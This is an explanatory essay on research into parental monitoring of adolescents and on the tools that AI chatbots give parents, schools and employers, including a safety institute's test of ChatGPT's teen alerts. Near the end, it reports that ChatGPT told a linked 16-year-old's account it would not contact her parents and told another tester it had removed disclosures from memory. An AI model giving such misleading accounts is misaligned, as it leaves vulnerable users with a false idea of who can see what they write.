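A parent who starts asking more questions when a child is 13 will probably hear less from that child at 16, whatever effect the questions have. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* (Lionetti, Palladino and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much families normally change by combining 31 longitudinal studies that used Stattin and Kerr's scales. The participants were aged 11 to 20, and nearly all the samples were Western. The table gives the change from the first survey to the last as Cohen's d.

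| Measure | Change over time (95% confidence interval) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Control | -0.40 (-0.54 to -0.25) | 17 |
| Parental knowledge | -0.25 (-0.33 to -0.16) | 9 |
| Solicitation, as parents reported it | -0.24 (-0.38 to -0.11) | 9 |
| Solicitation, as adolescents reported it | 0.04 (-0.10 to 0.18) | 8 |
| Disclosure | -0.15 (-0.20 to -0.09) | 15 |
| Secrecy | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.36) | 6 |

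Parents relaxed their rules most, while adolescents' disclosure fell much less. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.15 standard deviations means that about 56% of adolescents at the start of a study told their parents more than the average adolescent did at the end. This is a much smaller decline than the popular image of teenagers shutting their parents out would suggest. However, the scale covers friends, school and free time, and a teenager could keep talking about these while hiding one serious problem.

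Parents thought they were asking fewer questions as their children got older, but the children did not notice a decrease. Lionetti and colleagues suggest that questions may feel more intrusive as adolescents come to see more of their lives as private. If so, a father who asks half as often could still seem just as nosy to his daughter.

The meta-analysis provides a baseline for judging other studies. If disclosure falls by 0.15 standard deviations after parents begin to check on their children, that is roughly the decline to expect without the checking. The meta-analysis doesn't show what causes the decline, and the individual studies varied a great deal. Most of the research also concerns disclosure about free time and delinquency, and disclosure about distress may follow a different pattern. Lionetti and colleagues note that parents are often poorly informed about their children's mental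 health problems and that treatment tends to start long after the first symptoms.

### Three years in eight countries

Selçuk and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests so far of whether parents' questions and rules lead adolescents to disclose more. They used data on 1,215 adolescents in Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States, who answered questions at about ages 13, 15 and 16. The adolescents rated how much their parents asked, how many rules their parents set about giving information and getting permission, and how much psychological control their parents used. They also rated how warm, neglectful or overcontrolling their parents seemed, with overcontrol including wanting to control whatever the adolescent did.

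At 13, adolescents told their parents more if their parents asked more (a correlation of 0.44) or set more rules (0.35). But once Selçuk and colleagues accounted for earlier disclosure and the other kinds of parenting, neither asking nor rules predicted disclosure at the next survey. Asking did no detectable harm either. Adolescents whose parents asked more at 13 saw them as warmer at 15, but not as more overcontrolling.

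The result for asking changed when Selçuk and colleagues dropped the two questions about secrecy. Asking at 13 now predicted more disclosure at 15, and asking at 15 predicted more at 16. The effects were small, with one standard deviation more asking going with 0.11 standard deviations more disclosure at 15 and 0.09 at 16. The results were similar over both intervals, but they call for some caution because this was a check on the main analysis, not the test the researchers had set out to make.

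Parents' questions may get adolescents to talk more without getting them to hide less. A girl might tell her mother more about her friends each year and still not mention the one who sells pills. Selçuk and colleagues did not analyse the secrecy questions separately, so their study does not show whether this happens. It would matter to a parent who is mainly worried about danger, because the extra conversation could be reassuring even if it revealed nothing about the risks.

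Psychological control was the only kind of parenting that predicted less disclosure in the main analysis, and it did so indirectly. Adolescents whose parents used more of it at 13 felt more overcontrolled at 15, and those who felt more overcontrolled disclosed less at 16. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect effect of -0.010 (95% confidence interval -0.019 to -0.003). This means that one standard deviation more psychological control at 13 went with a hundredth of a standard deviation less disclosure at 16.

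No parent would notice a change this small in a single child. The true effect may be larger, because answers to the questions about overcontrol were not closely correlated with each other, and poor measurement usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The evidence supports the claim that feeling overcontrolled is one reason adolescents tell their parents less, but not the stronger claim that manipulative parents silence their children.

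Selçuk and colleagues expected parents' questions and rules to cause more resentment in more individualistic countries, such as Sweden, than in more collectivistic ones, such as Thailand. They found no reliable difference, but they sorted whole countries into two groups using a single index. This put a strict family in Rome in the same group as an easygoing one in Trollhättan, so the study could have missed real differences.

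Earlier longitudinal studies have mixed results on whether adolescents disclose more when their parents ask questions. Selçuk and colleagues cite research in which asking predicted more disclosure among Canadian adolescents, and among Dutch adolescents when mothers reported both the asking and the disclosure. Asking did not predict more disclosure when Dutch adolescents or fathers did the reporting, or in studies from the United States and Sweden. The results on rules are more consistent, since none of the longitudinal studies that Selçuk and colleagues review found that rules made adolescents more open.

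### What adolescents think their parents have a right to know

The same question can seem caring or intrusive depending on its subject. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe research by Smetana and colleagues, who found that American parents and adolescents often disagree about what parents should try to regulate. Adolescents tend to accept parents' authority over safety, or what psychologists call "prudential" matters, such as drugs or getting into a car with a drunk driver. They are much less likely to accept it over matters they consider personal, such as who they fancy or what they write in a diary. If parents try to monitor personal matters, their children may resist and look for ways around the monitoring.

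Many subjects are both safety matters and private ones. A mother may ask about her daughter's new boyfriend because he is 19 and drives too fast, while the daughter thinks the question is about whom she is allowed to love. A chatbot conversation about self-harm may also involve both a safety matter and a private quarrel.

Adolescents who accept that their parents have authority over a subject are more likely to feel obliged to tell them about it. Practical reasons also affect what they tell. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall interviewed American adolescents, some of whom said they told their parents things so that the parents would be there to help. Others left out details they thought unnecessary, for instance when they were going to a familiar place and had agreed on a time to be home. Some held back information to avoid punishment or unwanted control.

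Believing that parents have a right to know therefore isn't enough to make an adolescent tell them. A boy may accept that his parents should know about his drinking and still hide it because his father shouts. Being shouted at for telling the truth gives a child less reason to tell it again, and Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note that angry reactions to what adolescents disclose do not seem to help.

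How parents ask matters too. In Croatian focus groups cited by Selçuk and colleagues, adolescents saw open questions, such as "How was school today?", as a sign of interest and said they made it easier to talk. In another study, Turkish adolescents considered questions and rules highly legitimate and not intrusive. Research in Sweden and the Netherlands has more often linked such questions and rules with adolescents feeling that their privacy was invaded. Those studies did not separate ordinary questions from psychological control, so some of the resentment may have been a reaction to parents' coldness and use of guilt rather than to their questions.

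Lionetti and colleagues point out that more of a child's life becomes personal with age, and that parents themselves come to see less of it as their business. A 16-year-old who no longer tells her parents which friend she is texting may simply think she no longer has to.

### What repeated surveys cannot settle

Repeated surveys can show that asking came before a change in disclosure, but not that it caused the change. Suppose a 14-year-old usually tells her mother a good deal, scoring 2 out of 3 for disclosure. After a painful break-up she says less, and her score drops to 1. Her mother notices and asks more questions, which raises it to 1.5. A researcher who surveyed them before the break-up and a year later would record more asking and less telling, and might conclude that the questions had made her say less, when they had actually led her to say more.

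The opposite error is also possible. Some families talk more than others, with parents who ask a lot and children who answer. The formula adjusts for earlier disclosure to remove this difference, but a few questions measure a family's habits only roughly. In Selçuk and colleagues' study, adolescents' disclosure scores at 13 and 15 had a correlation of just 0.36. Some of the lasting difference between families can remain after the correction and look like an effect of asking.

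To find out whether asking helps a particular girl (a within-person effect), a researcher would compare the weeks when her mother asks more than usual with the weeks when she asks less. Selçuk and colleagues mainly compared adolescents with one another, so the small positive effects of asking they found could partly reflect some families being more talkative. Comparing weeks can still mislead, because a mother may ask more in a week when her daughter has exciting news that she would have shared anyway.

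All the ratings in Selçuk and colleagues' study came from the adolescents, which adds another uncertainty. An adolescent who is angry with his parents may say that they are cold and controlling and that he tells them nothing, so these answers would be correlated even if his parents behaved much like everyone else's. An experiment that taught a randomly chosen group of parents to ask more open questions would be stronger evidence, provided someone other than the adolescents also observed what the parents did.

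Selçuk and colleagues waited two years between the first and second surveys and one year between the second and third. Gaps this long may hide the effects that parents care about most, such as whether a teenager who is asked about a party the next day answers then. They cite a diary study and a study with weekly surveys, both of which suggest that adolescents disclose more when their parents ask.

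## Parents who read messages and track phones

A child can refuse to answer a parent's questions or break a rule about saying where she is going, but she has much less control over whether a parent secretly reads her messages. Psychologists call this snooping. It is the family practice closest to reading a child's chatbot transcript, although some chatbot services tell the child that a parent can look.

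Parents who ask questions or set rules get information only if the child complies. In *"Snooping" as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy*, Hawk, Becht and Branje (2016) used three studies of parents and adolescents to test whether snooping is just a more determined form of asking and setting rules. They found that it was a separate behaviour, less common than the other two and more strongly associated with problems in the adolescent's life and in the family. Those problems can prompt the snooping, as when a father finds cannabis in a school bag and so has a new reason to look at the phone.

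Digital snooping may bother adolescents more than other kinds. Laird and Hawk (2024), in *Adolescents' perceptions of privacy violations by parents, siblings, and friends*, asked 158 adolescents, aged about 17 on average, about four types of behaviour that might invade their privacy. The adolescents felt most invaded when the behaviour involved electronics and information, when a family member did it, and when it threatened to expose a secret. A mother reading a chatbot conversation on her daughter's phone could meet all three conditions.

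The adolescents also felt more invaded by things that happened rarely and that they thought they could control. This seems odd, because control usually makes an intrusion easier to bear. Perhaps a girl whose passcode has always kept people out is more shocked when her mother gets past it than a girl whose mother checks her phone every Sunday.

### Felt invasion and what parents know a year later

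The main evidence that prying backfires comes from the Netherlands. Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013), in *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, followed 497 adolescents and both their parents for three years, starting when the adolescents were about 13. The adolescents reported how much they felt their parents invaded their privacy and how much they kept secret. Mothers and fathers reported how much they knew about their child's life. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy more, both parents reported knowing less a year later.

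The researchers then tested for mediation, with secrecy as the step between prying and what mothers know. In this sequence, a boy who feels that his mother pries hides more, so she knows less. The mothers' data was consistent with this, and also with mothers noticing the secrecy. Boys and girls who said they kept more secrets had mothers who saw them as more secretive, and those mothers reported knowing less.

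In that last step, the mothers were rating their own knowledge, so lower ratings may not mean that they knew less. A mother who realises that her son is hiding things may lower her rating even if she knows as much as before. If he hides things so well that she suspects nothing, she may still believe she is well informed. The study is therefore better evidence about how informed mothers feel than about how much they know.

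Secrecy did not explain why the fathers knew less. Fathers may learn much of what they know from mothers, so a child's secrecy would affect their knowledge only indirectly, but there could be other explanations.

In an American study, *Longitudinal Associations Among Perceived Intrusive Parental Monitoring, Adolescent Internalization of Values*, Son and Padilla-Walker (2022) tested another way that prying might lead to secrecy. They surveyed 448 adolescents once a year for three years from 2009 and looked at whether the adolescents accepted their parents' values about unsupervised time as their own. For example, a girl might stay away from a party with older boys because she thinks it is unsafe, not just because her father would be angry.

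Adolescents who found their parents' monitoring intrusive later accepted these values less. Those who accepted them less told both parents less and kept more secrets a year later. But when Son and Padilla-Walker tested the whole sequence from intrusive monitoring to secrecy, the effect was not statistically significant. Indirect effects like this tend to be small, as in Selçuk and colleagues' study, and a survey of 448 people could easily miss one. The results are compatible with intrusive monitoring making adolescents more secretive by weakening their acceptance of these values, but they do not establish it.

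Researchers did not watch parents read anything in either study. Felt invasion is an adolescent's judgement, and ordinary questions can also produce it. If a mother read her son's messages and he never found out, his felt-invasion score would not rise.

### Does secrecy provoke the prying?

Parents may also pry because their child has become secretive. In *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues tested whether prying leads to secrecy as well as the reverse, with 244 Dutch adolescents from one large school. In three questionnaires, three months apart, the adolescents rated statements about their parents, such as that they "are always nosing into my business", and said how much they hid about school, their free time, and their nights and weekends.

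The team first used the conventional kind of analysis behind the 2013 result, and found that prying and secrecy seemed to reinforce each other. Adolescents who felt more invaded became slightly more secretive (a standardised effect of 0.11), and those who were more secretive came to feel slightly more invaded (0.08).

Dietvorst and colleagues then added a "random intercept", which estimates each adolescent's usual level of secrecy and felt invasion, to separate within-person effects from lasting differences between families. This let them examine what happens when an adolescent hides more than usual. The correction removed about 60% of the variation in each measure, the share that came from lasting differences between adolescents.

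Adolescents who were generally more secretive also generally felt more invaded, with a strong correlation of 0.65. But when an adolescent became more secretive than usual, they felt less invaded three months later (-0.39 over the first interval and -0.27 over the second). Feeling more invaded than usual did not significantly predict a change in secrecy.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a group reverses within each member. Suppose Ruben scores 2.2 for secrecy and 3.2 for felt invasion in autumn, then 2.8 for both in winter. Sanne scores 1.0 and 1.7 in autumn, then 1.4 and 1.3 in winter. In both seasons, Ruben is more secretive than Sanne and feels more invaded. But both feel less invaded in winter, when they hide more.

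Secrecy might reduce prying because parents cannot ask about a party they have never heard of. Or it may only make adolescents feel that their private life is safer. Either way, parents could mistake the lack of conflict that follows for trust.

The Dutch result is too uncertain to overturn the earlier one by itself. Only 183 of the 244 adolescents answered each of the later questionnaires, and most reported very little secrecy, with an average of about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model also assumes the effect is the same for everyone, though some adolescents may retaliate against prying while others give in.

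Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, used the same kind of model and found nearly the opposite. They surveyed 289 Chinese adolescents, also aged about 13 at the start, three times over a year. When these adolescents felt that their parents were invading their privacy more than usual, they later told their parents less and hid more. Changes in how much they told or hid did not predict how invaded they felt later.

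| Study | Time between reports | After an adolescent felt more invaded than usual | After an adolescent hid or told more than usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Netherlands | Three months | No significant change in secrecy | Hiding more: felt less invaded |
| Peng and colleagues, China | Six months | Told parents less and hid more | No significant change in felt invasion |

The obvious difference between the studies is the country, but their results may also differ because reactions take longer than three months to appear, or because the two samples differ by chance. Both studies are evidence against the idea that prying and secrecy steadily increase each other, because each found an effect in only one direction, and the direction differed between them.

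### From one day to the next

A girl may be furious the day after her mother reads her messages but have forgotten about it a few months later. For *Daily Associations Between Perceived Maternal Privacy Invasion and Youth Information Management* (2026), Gao and colleagues collected more than 2,800 daily reports from 146 young people in China over a month, according to Omnicuris, a medical education service. On days when the young people felt that their mothers invaded their privacy more than usual, they also kept more secrets. Because both happened on the same day, the study does not show which came first.

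The order of events is clearer in another result. When these young people told their mothers more than usual, they felt a greater invasion of their privacy the next day. A boy who mentions a new girlfriend at dinner may face questions about her at breakfast. If this happens every time, he could learn that he has less privacy when he tells his mother a little than when he tells her nothing. The same might happen if a daughter tells her mother that a chatbot helped her through a bad night, and her mother then asks to read the conversation.

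In *Associations between youth disclosure, concealment, and autonomy in daily life* (2026), 179 adolescents kept diaries for 21 days. They felt more autonomous after days when they had told their mothers more than usual, and the increase was about the same whether or not the mother tended to be intrusive. Their sense of autonomy did not change significantly after days when they had hidden more than usual.

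The two diary studies are compatible. A mother who hears about the girlfriend may ask too many questions and still let her son stay out later, because she now knows where he is. But neither study measured whether such reactions led children to tell their parents more or less in the following weeks.

### What Dutch parents track

Most digital monitoring involves less personal material than messages. *Tracking Teens* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2025) surveyed 525 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents aged 11 to 18. It asked about parents' monitoring of school results and attendance through online school portals, spending through banking apps, and location. Almost all the parents (99.6%) looked at one or more of these. That figure would include a parent who opened the school portal once a year.

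| What parents looked at | Parents who looked | Adolescents who found it very acceptable | Adolescents who found it unacceptable | Adolescents who thought parents looked more often than they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School results | 96% | 71% | 5% | 33% |
| Spending | 90% | 68% | 6% | 42% |
| Location | 66% | 39% | 26% | 29% |

The figure for location tracking was similar in a survey by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, where 65% of parents of 6- to 18-year-olds used some form of it (DutchNews, *Many Dutch parents track their children's location, survey finds*, 2026). The respondents belonged to RTL's viewer panel, so they may not represent Dutch parents in general.

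The last column of the table comes from 271 pairs who answered a second questionnaire six months later. Depending on the subject, 40% to 52% of adolescents correctly judged how often their parents looked, and most of the others overestimated it. Perceived monitoring can therefore exceed actual monitoring even in families that track openly. But 18% or 19% of adolescents underestimated how often their parents looked, and they could be upset to find out.

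Acceptance also depended on how often parents looked. When Boele and colleagues asked 335 of the adolescents how often it was reasonable for parents to check, just under half chose once a month for school results and for spending. Only about 10% accepted daily checks.

*Tracking Teens* found that adolescents whose parents tracked them more often did not report worse mental health. Those parents did tend to be more protective and more troubled by uncertainty, and parents who feared being abandoned checked their child's location more. The English version of the findings suggests that tracking may reflect the parents' insecurities, but tracking may also make parents anxious.

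American research has found a more worrying pattern. *Digital location tracking* (Burnell, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) examined parents' use of technology to track their adolescents' location. According to Foos and Manning's *The monitored generation*, about half of the parents and adolescents reported tracking, and it often went with aggressive or deviant behaviour and alcohol use, particularly among older adolescents. Parents may have started tracking because their children drank, or the children may have reacted badly to being tracked. The Dutch team measured different problems, such as mental distress and pressure from school, so the results do not directly conflict.

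None of this shows how adolescents would react if their parents read what they wrote. The Dutch survey did not cover messages, or whether adolescents who accepted tracking told their parents more than those who objected. Approval was much lower for tracking location than for tracking school results, and it might well be lower still for reading messages. The school would report a mathematics mark anyway, but a message to a friend may contain a thought the writer has not decided to share with any adult.

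### Agreed tracking and covert reading

Young people seem to tolerate monitoring better when they have some say in it. In research described on the Oxford Internet Institute's page for Dr Ekaterina Hertog, acceptance of monitoring technology depended largely on whether families discussed it openly and whether it left adolescents room to become independent. Location tracking was generally more acceptable than tools that monitor a child's online activity, especially when parents shared their own location too. Students at private schools reported the most parental controls but were also more likely to use the technology to regulate themselves.

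VoiceBox, an organisation that works with young people, collected comments that link covert monitoring to telling parents less. One young person quoted by Foos and Manning said that if parents are spying, "you're not gonna want to talk to them about anything serious". Surveys that ask whether young people accept monitoring miss this reaction, though people who write to such an organisation may have stronger views than most.

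Foos and Manning also cite a University of Wisconsin study in which teenagers who felt they had a say in their family's digital rules reported more trust in their parents. Parents who already trust their children may be more willing to negotiate, so the negotiation may not have produced the trust.

These studies don't show that open reading is harmless and covert reading is harmful. They often differ in several ways at once, including whether parents monitor location or online activity, whether the child agreed, and whether the monitoring is secret. A fair test would compare parents who read messages with their child's agreement to parents who read the same kind of messages in secret, but no ethics committee is likely to approve such a study.

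Reasoning suggests that open and secret monitoring fail at different times. A boy who has agreed to let his father read his messages can leave things out or use another app from the first day. If his father reads them in secret, the boy has no reason to hold back, and at first his father may learn more. But when the father acts on something he could only have read, the boy may work out what happened, and then he has both a reason to hide things and a grievance. The mother in Song and colleagues' study who read her son's chat about a scolding would have taken this risk if she had raised it with him.

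An agreement to be monitored can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Foos and Manning describe a student in the United States whose parents installed a tracking app when he was at high school and insisted that he keep it at university. His mother called whenever he left a set area. Once, when he was 19, she asked the campus police to check on him because he was not in his room and did not answer his phone at eight in the morning. He had spent the night at a friend's house. The app correctly showed her that he was out, but not whether he was safe. Foos and Manning propose that permission to monitor should expire after a fixed period, so that families have to discuss it again.

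*Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age* (2025), a review of how parents monitor adolescents' media use, calls the research on how common such monitoring is, what leads to it and whether it works "limited and inconclusive".

### Family duty and privacy in China

Peng and colleagues found that Chinese adolescents defended their privacy when they felt their parents had invaded it, even in a culture that expects children to defer to their parents. Boys and girls reacted similarly. Within the same survey period, feeling invaded and keeping secrets were more strongly linked among adolescents in cities than in the countryside, which suggests that national averages can hide differences within a country.

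Family values may soften the reaction without removing it. In the month-long diary study that Omnicuris describes, young people who felt a stronger duty to help their family showed a smaller rise in secrecy on days when they felt invaded. They may have been more likely to see their mother's prying as care. They may also have felt guiltier about hiding things, which would make them more open without making them happier.

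Some Chinese students avoid a confrontation by controlling what their parents can see. *Digital boundaries*, a study of students and their parents on the messaging service WeChat, describes how young people hide parts of their accounts from their parents or use privacy settings to exclude them from certain posts. A son can keep his mother as a contact and let her see photographs of his lunch, but hide a post telling his friends that he has failed an exam. Removing her from his contacts would be an open refusal, and many Chinese families regard honesty with parents as part of a child's duty to them. Hiding posts lets him appear to fulfil that duty, and she may not realise that anything is missing.

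### Adolescents at high risk

Parents of a child in serious danger may care more about preventing harm than about whether the child confides in them. Foos and Manning accept that being able to locate a child can be crucial if the child has a severe medical condition or abuses drugs. They add that tracking may be one of the few ways for poorer families in dangerous neighbourhoods to keep a child safe. Foos and Manning work with families and their arguments are sensible, but they give no measurements of how often tracking prevented harm.

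The better evidence that supervision can help is about parents asking questions rather than reading messages. In the 2010 study by Laird and colleagues, mothers' questions seemed to help adolescents who were often unsupervised or doubted their parents' right to know. But adolescents know when they are being questioned and can decide how to answer, so the result can't show whether secretly reading the same adolescents' messages would help.

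Surveys may also miss a benefit of snooping, because parents are more likely to snoop when something is already wrong. Suppose a mother reads her son's messages, learns that he is buying opioids and gets him into treatment. A questionnaire that month would record a snooping mother, a son with a drug problem and a bad relationship between them. Their case would strengthen the correlation between snooping and family problems, even though the snooping might have saved the son's life.

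To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare boys like him with boys who had the same drug problem but whose mothers did not read their messages. They would also need to follow both groups long enough to detect any harm. If he later buys from a dealer through an account his mother cannot see, reading his messages may have helped her once but made her less able to notice a relapse.

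## What AI products show to parents, teachers, employers and companies

The company that runs a chatbot decides how much of a user's conversations a parent, teacher or manager can see, and it can change the rules in an update. OpenAI and Meta both did so several times in 2026.

### ChatGPT's warnings to parents

In September 2025, OpenAI began warning parents about possible self-harm by their teenagers. In the original design, described in its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. The company expected some false alarms but preferred them to staying silent.

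In July 2026, OpenAI also began telling parents when it bans their teenager's linked account for violent activity. It said that fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger and abstract questions should not trigger these notices. A teenager who writes a short story about a shooting should therefore not trigger one, provided that OpenAI can tell that the story is fiction and not a plan.

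In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that apply when users give their age as 13 to 17 or when software estimates that they are under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company also promised to send parents notices about eating disorders. The protections switch on automatically, but parents get notices only if they and their teenager have linked their accounts, and either can refuse the other's invitation.

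Under rules OpenAI published in late 2026, reviewers also check concerns about disordered eating before a notice goes out. Notices about violence may follow a different process. Parents may also hear that ChatGPT has ended a conversation or suspended an account over a threat of violence, although not every family has this feature yet.

The notices about eating disorders cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for programming. Voice conversations cannot trigger the notices about suspensions. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so if the parents live apart, one may have to rely on the other to pass on a warning.

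A parent who receives a notice cannot get the transcript from OpenAI's support staff. The company advises asking the teenager about their immediate safety and listening without judgement. Its help page doesn't mention telling the teenager that a notice was sent, so the 15-year-old might first learn of it when her mother comes into her room.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users aged 18 or over (19 in Korea) name one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. Teenagers can choose only whether to link with a parent.

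### Meta's topic lists and Character.AI's weekly reports

Meta's list of topics does not show parents exactly what their teenager asked. If a teenager asks how to code a website, the parent may see "Technology". According to Meta, when a teenager asks about one sub-topic, the parent sees the main topic and all its possible sub-topics. If one topic covered sleep, diet and mental health, a father whose son asked how to fall asleep before an exam might wonder whether the boy had also asked about diet or mental health.

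If the list is empty and shows "No topics available yet", the teenager may still be using the chatbot. Their messages may have been too short to sort or given too little context.

In October 2026, Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that parents there also see the topics teenagers discuss but not the conversations. According to *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026), the tools are available worldwide and let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app.

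Meta's alerts about suicide and self-harm work separately from the list. They started in July for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* added that the company was building a way to alert first responders if someone seemed at imminent risk of suicide. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reported that by the end of October Meta was also alerting parents whose teenagers repeatedly searched Facebook for self-harm content. A teenager who avoids the subject with the chatbot could therefore still trigger an alert by repeatedly searching for it on Facebook.

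Character.AI's Parental Insights, introduced in March 2025, shows even less of what a teenager writes. Once the teenager enters a parent's email address, the parent gets a weekly email listing the time the child spent on the service and the characters the child talked to most. A mother might learn that her son spent nine hours with a character called "Therapist", but not why. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, so the reports now cover much less conversation for teenagers who gave their real age.

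### Full records at school and at work

Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, shows adults the whole conversation, and Khan Academy has also emailed the responsible adult when moderation software flags a message. A school might need alerts as well as transcripts, because few teachers have time to read everything. A teacher whose 120 pupils each have two conversations a week would need 12 hours a week to read them all, at three minutes per conversation.

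A workplace administrator who can export a year of an employee's prompts probably has no reason to read them until there is a complaint, a leak or a lawsuit. The employee may then have to explain a question that nobody noticed at the time. Switching to a private account would keep later questions out of the log but would not remove the earlier ones.

| Product | What the overseer sees | What triggers it | Does a person check first? | What the user knows | How the user can avoid it |
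|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linked teen account: self-harm and eating disorders | One parent gets a brief description of the concern | Signs of serious risk | Yes | The teenager has agreed to the link | Unlink (the parent gets a notice), or use another account |
| ChatGPT, linked teen account: violence | One parent learns of a ban, suspension or ended conversation | OpenAI's action against the account or conversation | The process may differ | The teenager has agreed to the link | As above |
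| Meta AI with supervision | Parents get up to ten topics a week, plus alerts | Topics: any message that software can sort. Alerts: signs of suicide or self-harm | Topics: no. Alerts: yes | The teenager sees the same topics | Use an unsupervised account or another chatbot |
| Character.AI's Parental Insights | Parents get time spent and top characters | A weekly email | No | The teenager enters the parent's address | Use another account or chatbot |
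| Khanmigo | Parents, and some teachers and administrators, can read both sides of the chat | Nothing; the record is always there | No | Khan Academy tells the child | Use another chatbot |
| ChatGPT account managed by an employer or school | Some administrators may read and export prompts, files and answers | Nothing; access depends on settings, role and law | No | Depends on the organisation | Use a personal account |

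The last column shows how easily a user can move a conversation to where it isn't monitored. Unlinking a ChatGPT account from a parent's is the most conspicuous way to do this, because the parent is notified. A user who logs out or opens a second account with a false birth date leaves the link in place, so the parent may still believe it works.

OpenAI tries to identify teenagers who use adult accounts, but this may take up to two weeks. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI had not moved the accounts to the teenage version by the end of the test, though it might have done so in the second week. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies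 on several signals and adds some protections while it decides (*Not safe for kids*, 2026).

### A test of ChatGPT's alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. The institute's testers also examined whether OpenAI's warnings reach parents. They had already been testing ChatGPT in July and August 2026, so they could send the same messages again when OpenAI launched the teenage version. They sent more than 4,000 messages in total, on subjects from homework to suicide, and the institute published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*.

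The best-known result comes from one paid account, registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account. After the launch, testers used it to send 450 messages about many mental health conditions. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent's account received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both arrived within an hour of testing on those subjects, but neither included the time of the conversation. OpenAI sent no further alerts, though testers kept raising the same subjects.

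Alerts had been slower before the launch. On a different 13-year-old's account, testers sent 990 messages over several weeks, of which the psychiatrists considered 541 serious enough for a crisis resource. These messages also triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it.

The testers then tried to find out how much it takes to trigger an alert. They created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. On each, a tester posed as one of four invented teenagers. One was a 14-year-old who wanted to end her life, another was a 13-year-old who cut herself, and the other two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and every one included an explicit disclosure. No parent's account received an alert.

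The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a girl who had used ChatGPT only for homework would be poorly protected the first time she said she was suicidal. By contrast, the testers said, similar disclosures to AI mental health apps made for teenagers had led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

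ChatGPT also gave at least one tester the wrong idea of who might find out. On a 16-year-old's linked account, with notifications on, it said it would not contact her parents. This may be literally true, because OpenAI's staff, not ChatGPT, decide whether to send a notice, but a teenager would probably take it as a promise of secrecy. On another account, a tester who had described hearing voices wrote that it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it, and ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory. That memory is separate from the conversation, so a user could wrongly believe that reviewers could no longer see what she had written.

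### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI says much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company first checks the parent's identity, which can take several hours, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once the accounts are linked, it aims to send alerts in less than an hour.

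This is a serious objection, because testing an account that cannot yet send alerts doesn't measure how well the system detects danger. The institute rechecked its new accounts and found that testers had used some within three hours of linking and others later. It stands by its conclusion. Fowler, who writes from inside the institute, reports failures "well beyond that window" in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026).

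The institute did not publish how many accounts were in each group, which affects how much can be concluded from the lack of alerts. If six had been linked for long enough and OpenAI's system caught 39% of such conversations, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of no alerts. Getting no alerts from six accounts would therefore make a reliable system very unlikely, but it would not show that alerts never work on new accounts.

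The delay is also a problem in itself, because a parent may link the accounts during a child's crisis, when the alerts are most needed, and assume that they work immediately. OpenAI has since added to its help page that the alerts may take a few hours to start.

The evidence that alerts depend on an account's history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for longer, contained far more messages and were on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free. Any of these differences might explain the result. Testers could separate these explanations by linking several accounts, using them only for homework for a month, and then posing as a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time.

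"Two alerts in 450 prompts" also makes the system look worse than the evidence justifies. Many of the messages were about conditions for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts, and some needed no crisis resource. Even when a hotline number is appropriate, a warning to a parent may not be, and a mother wouldn't want 251 separate alerts about one child. The share of episodes of real danger that led to at least one timely alert would be a more useful measure, but it can't be reliably estimated from a single account.

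Both sides have interests in the dispute. OpenAI is defending its product. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, including from makers of some of the products it evaluates. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. OpenAI had consulted Common Sense Media about the original parental controls, so Common Sense Media was not hostile to the idea of alerts.

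### Missed warnings and false alarms

An alert system can miss a child in danger or flag one who is safe, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Human review helps but doesn't remove this tradeoff.

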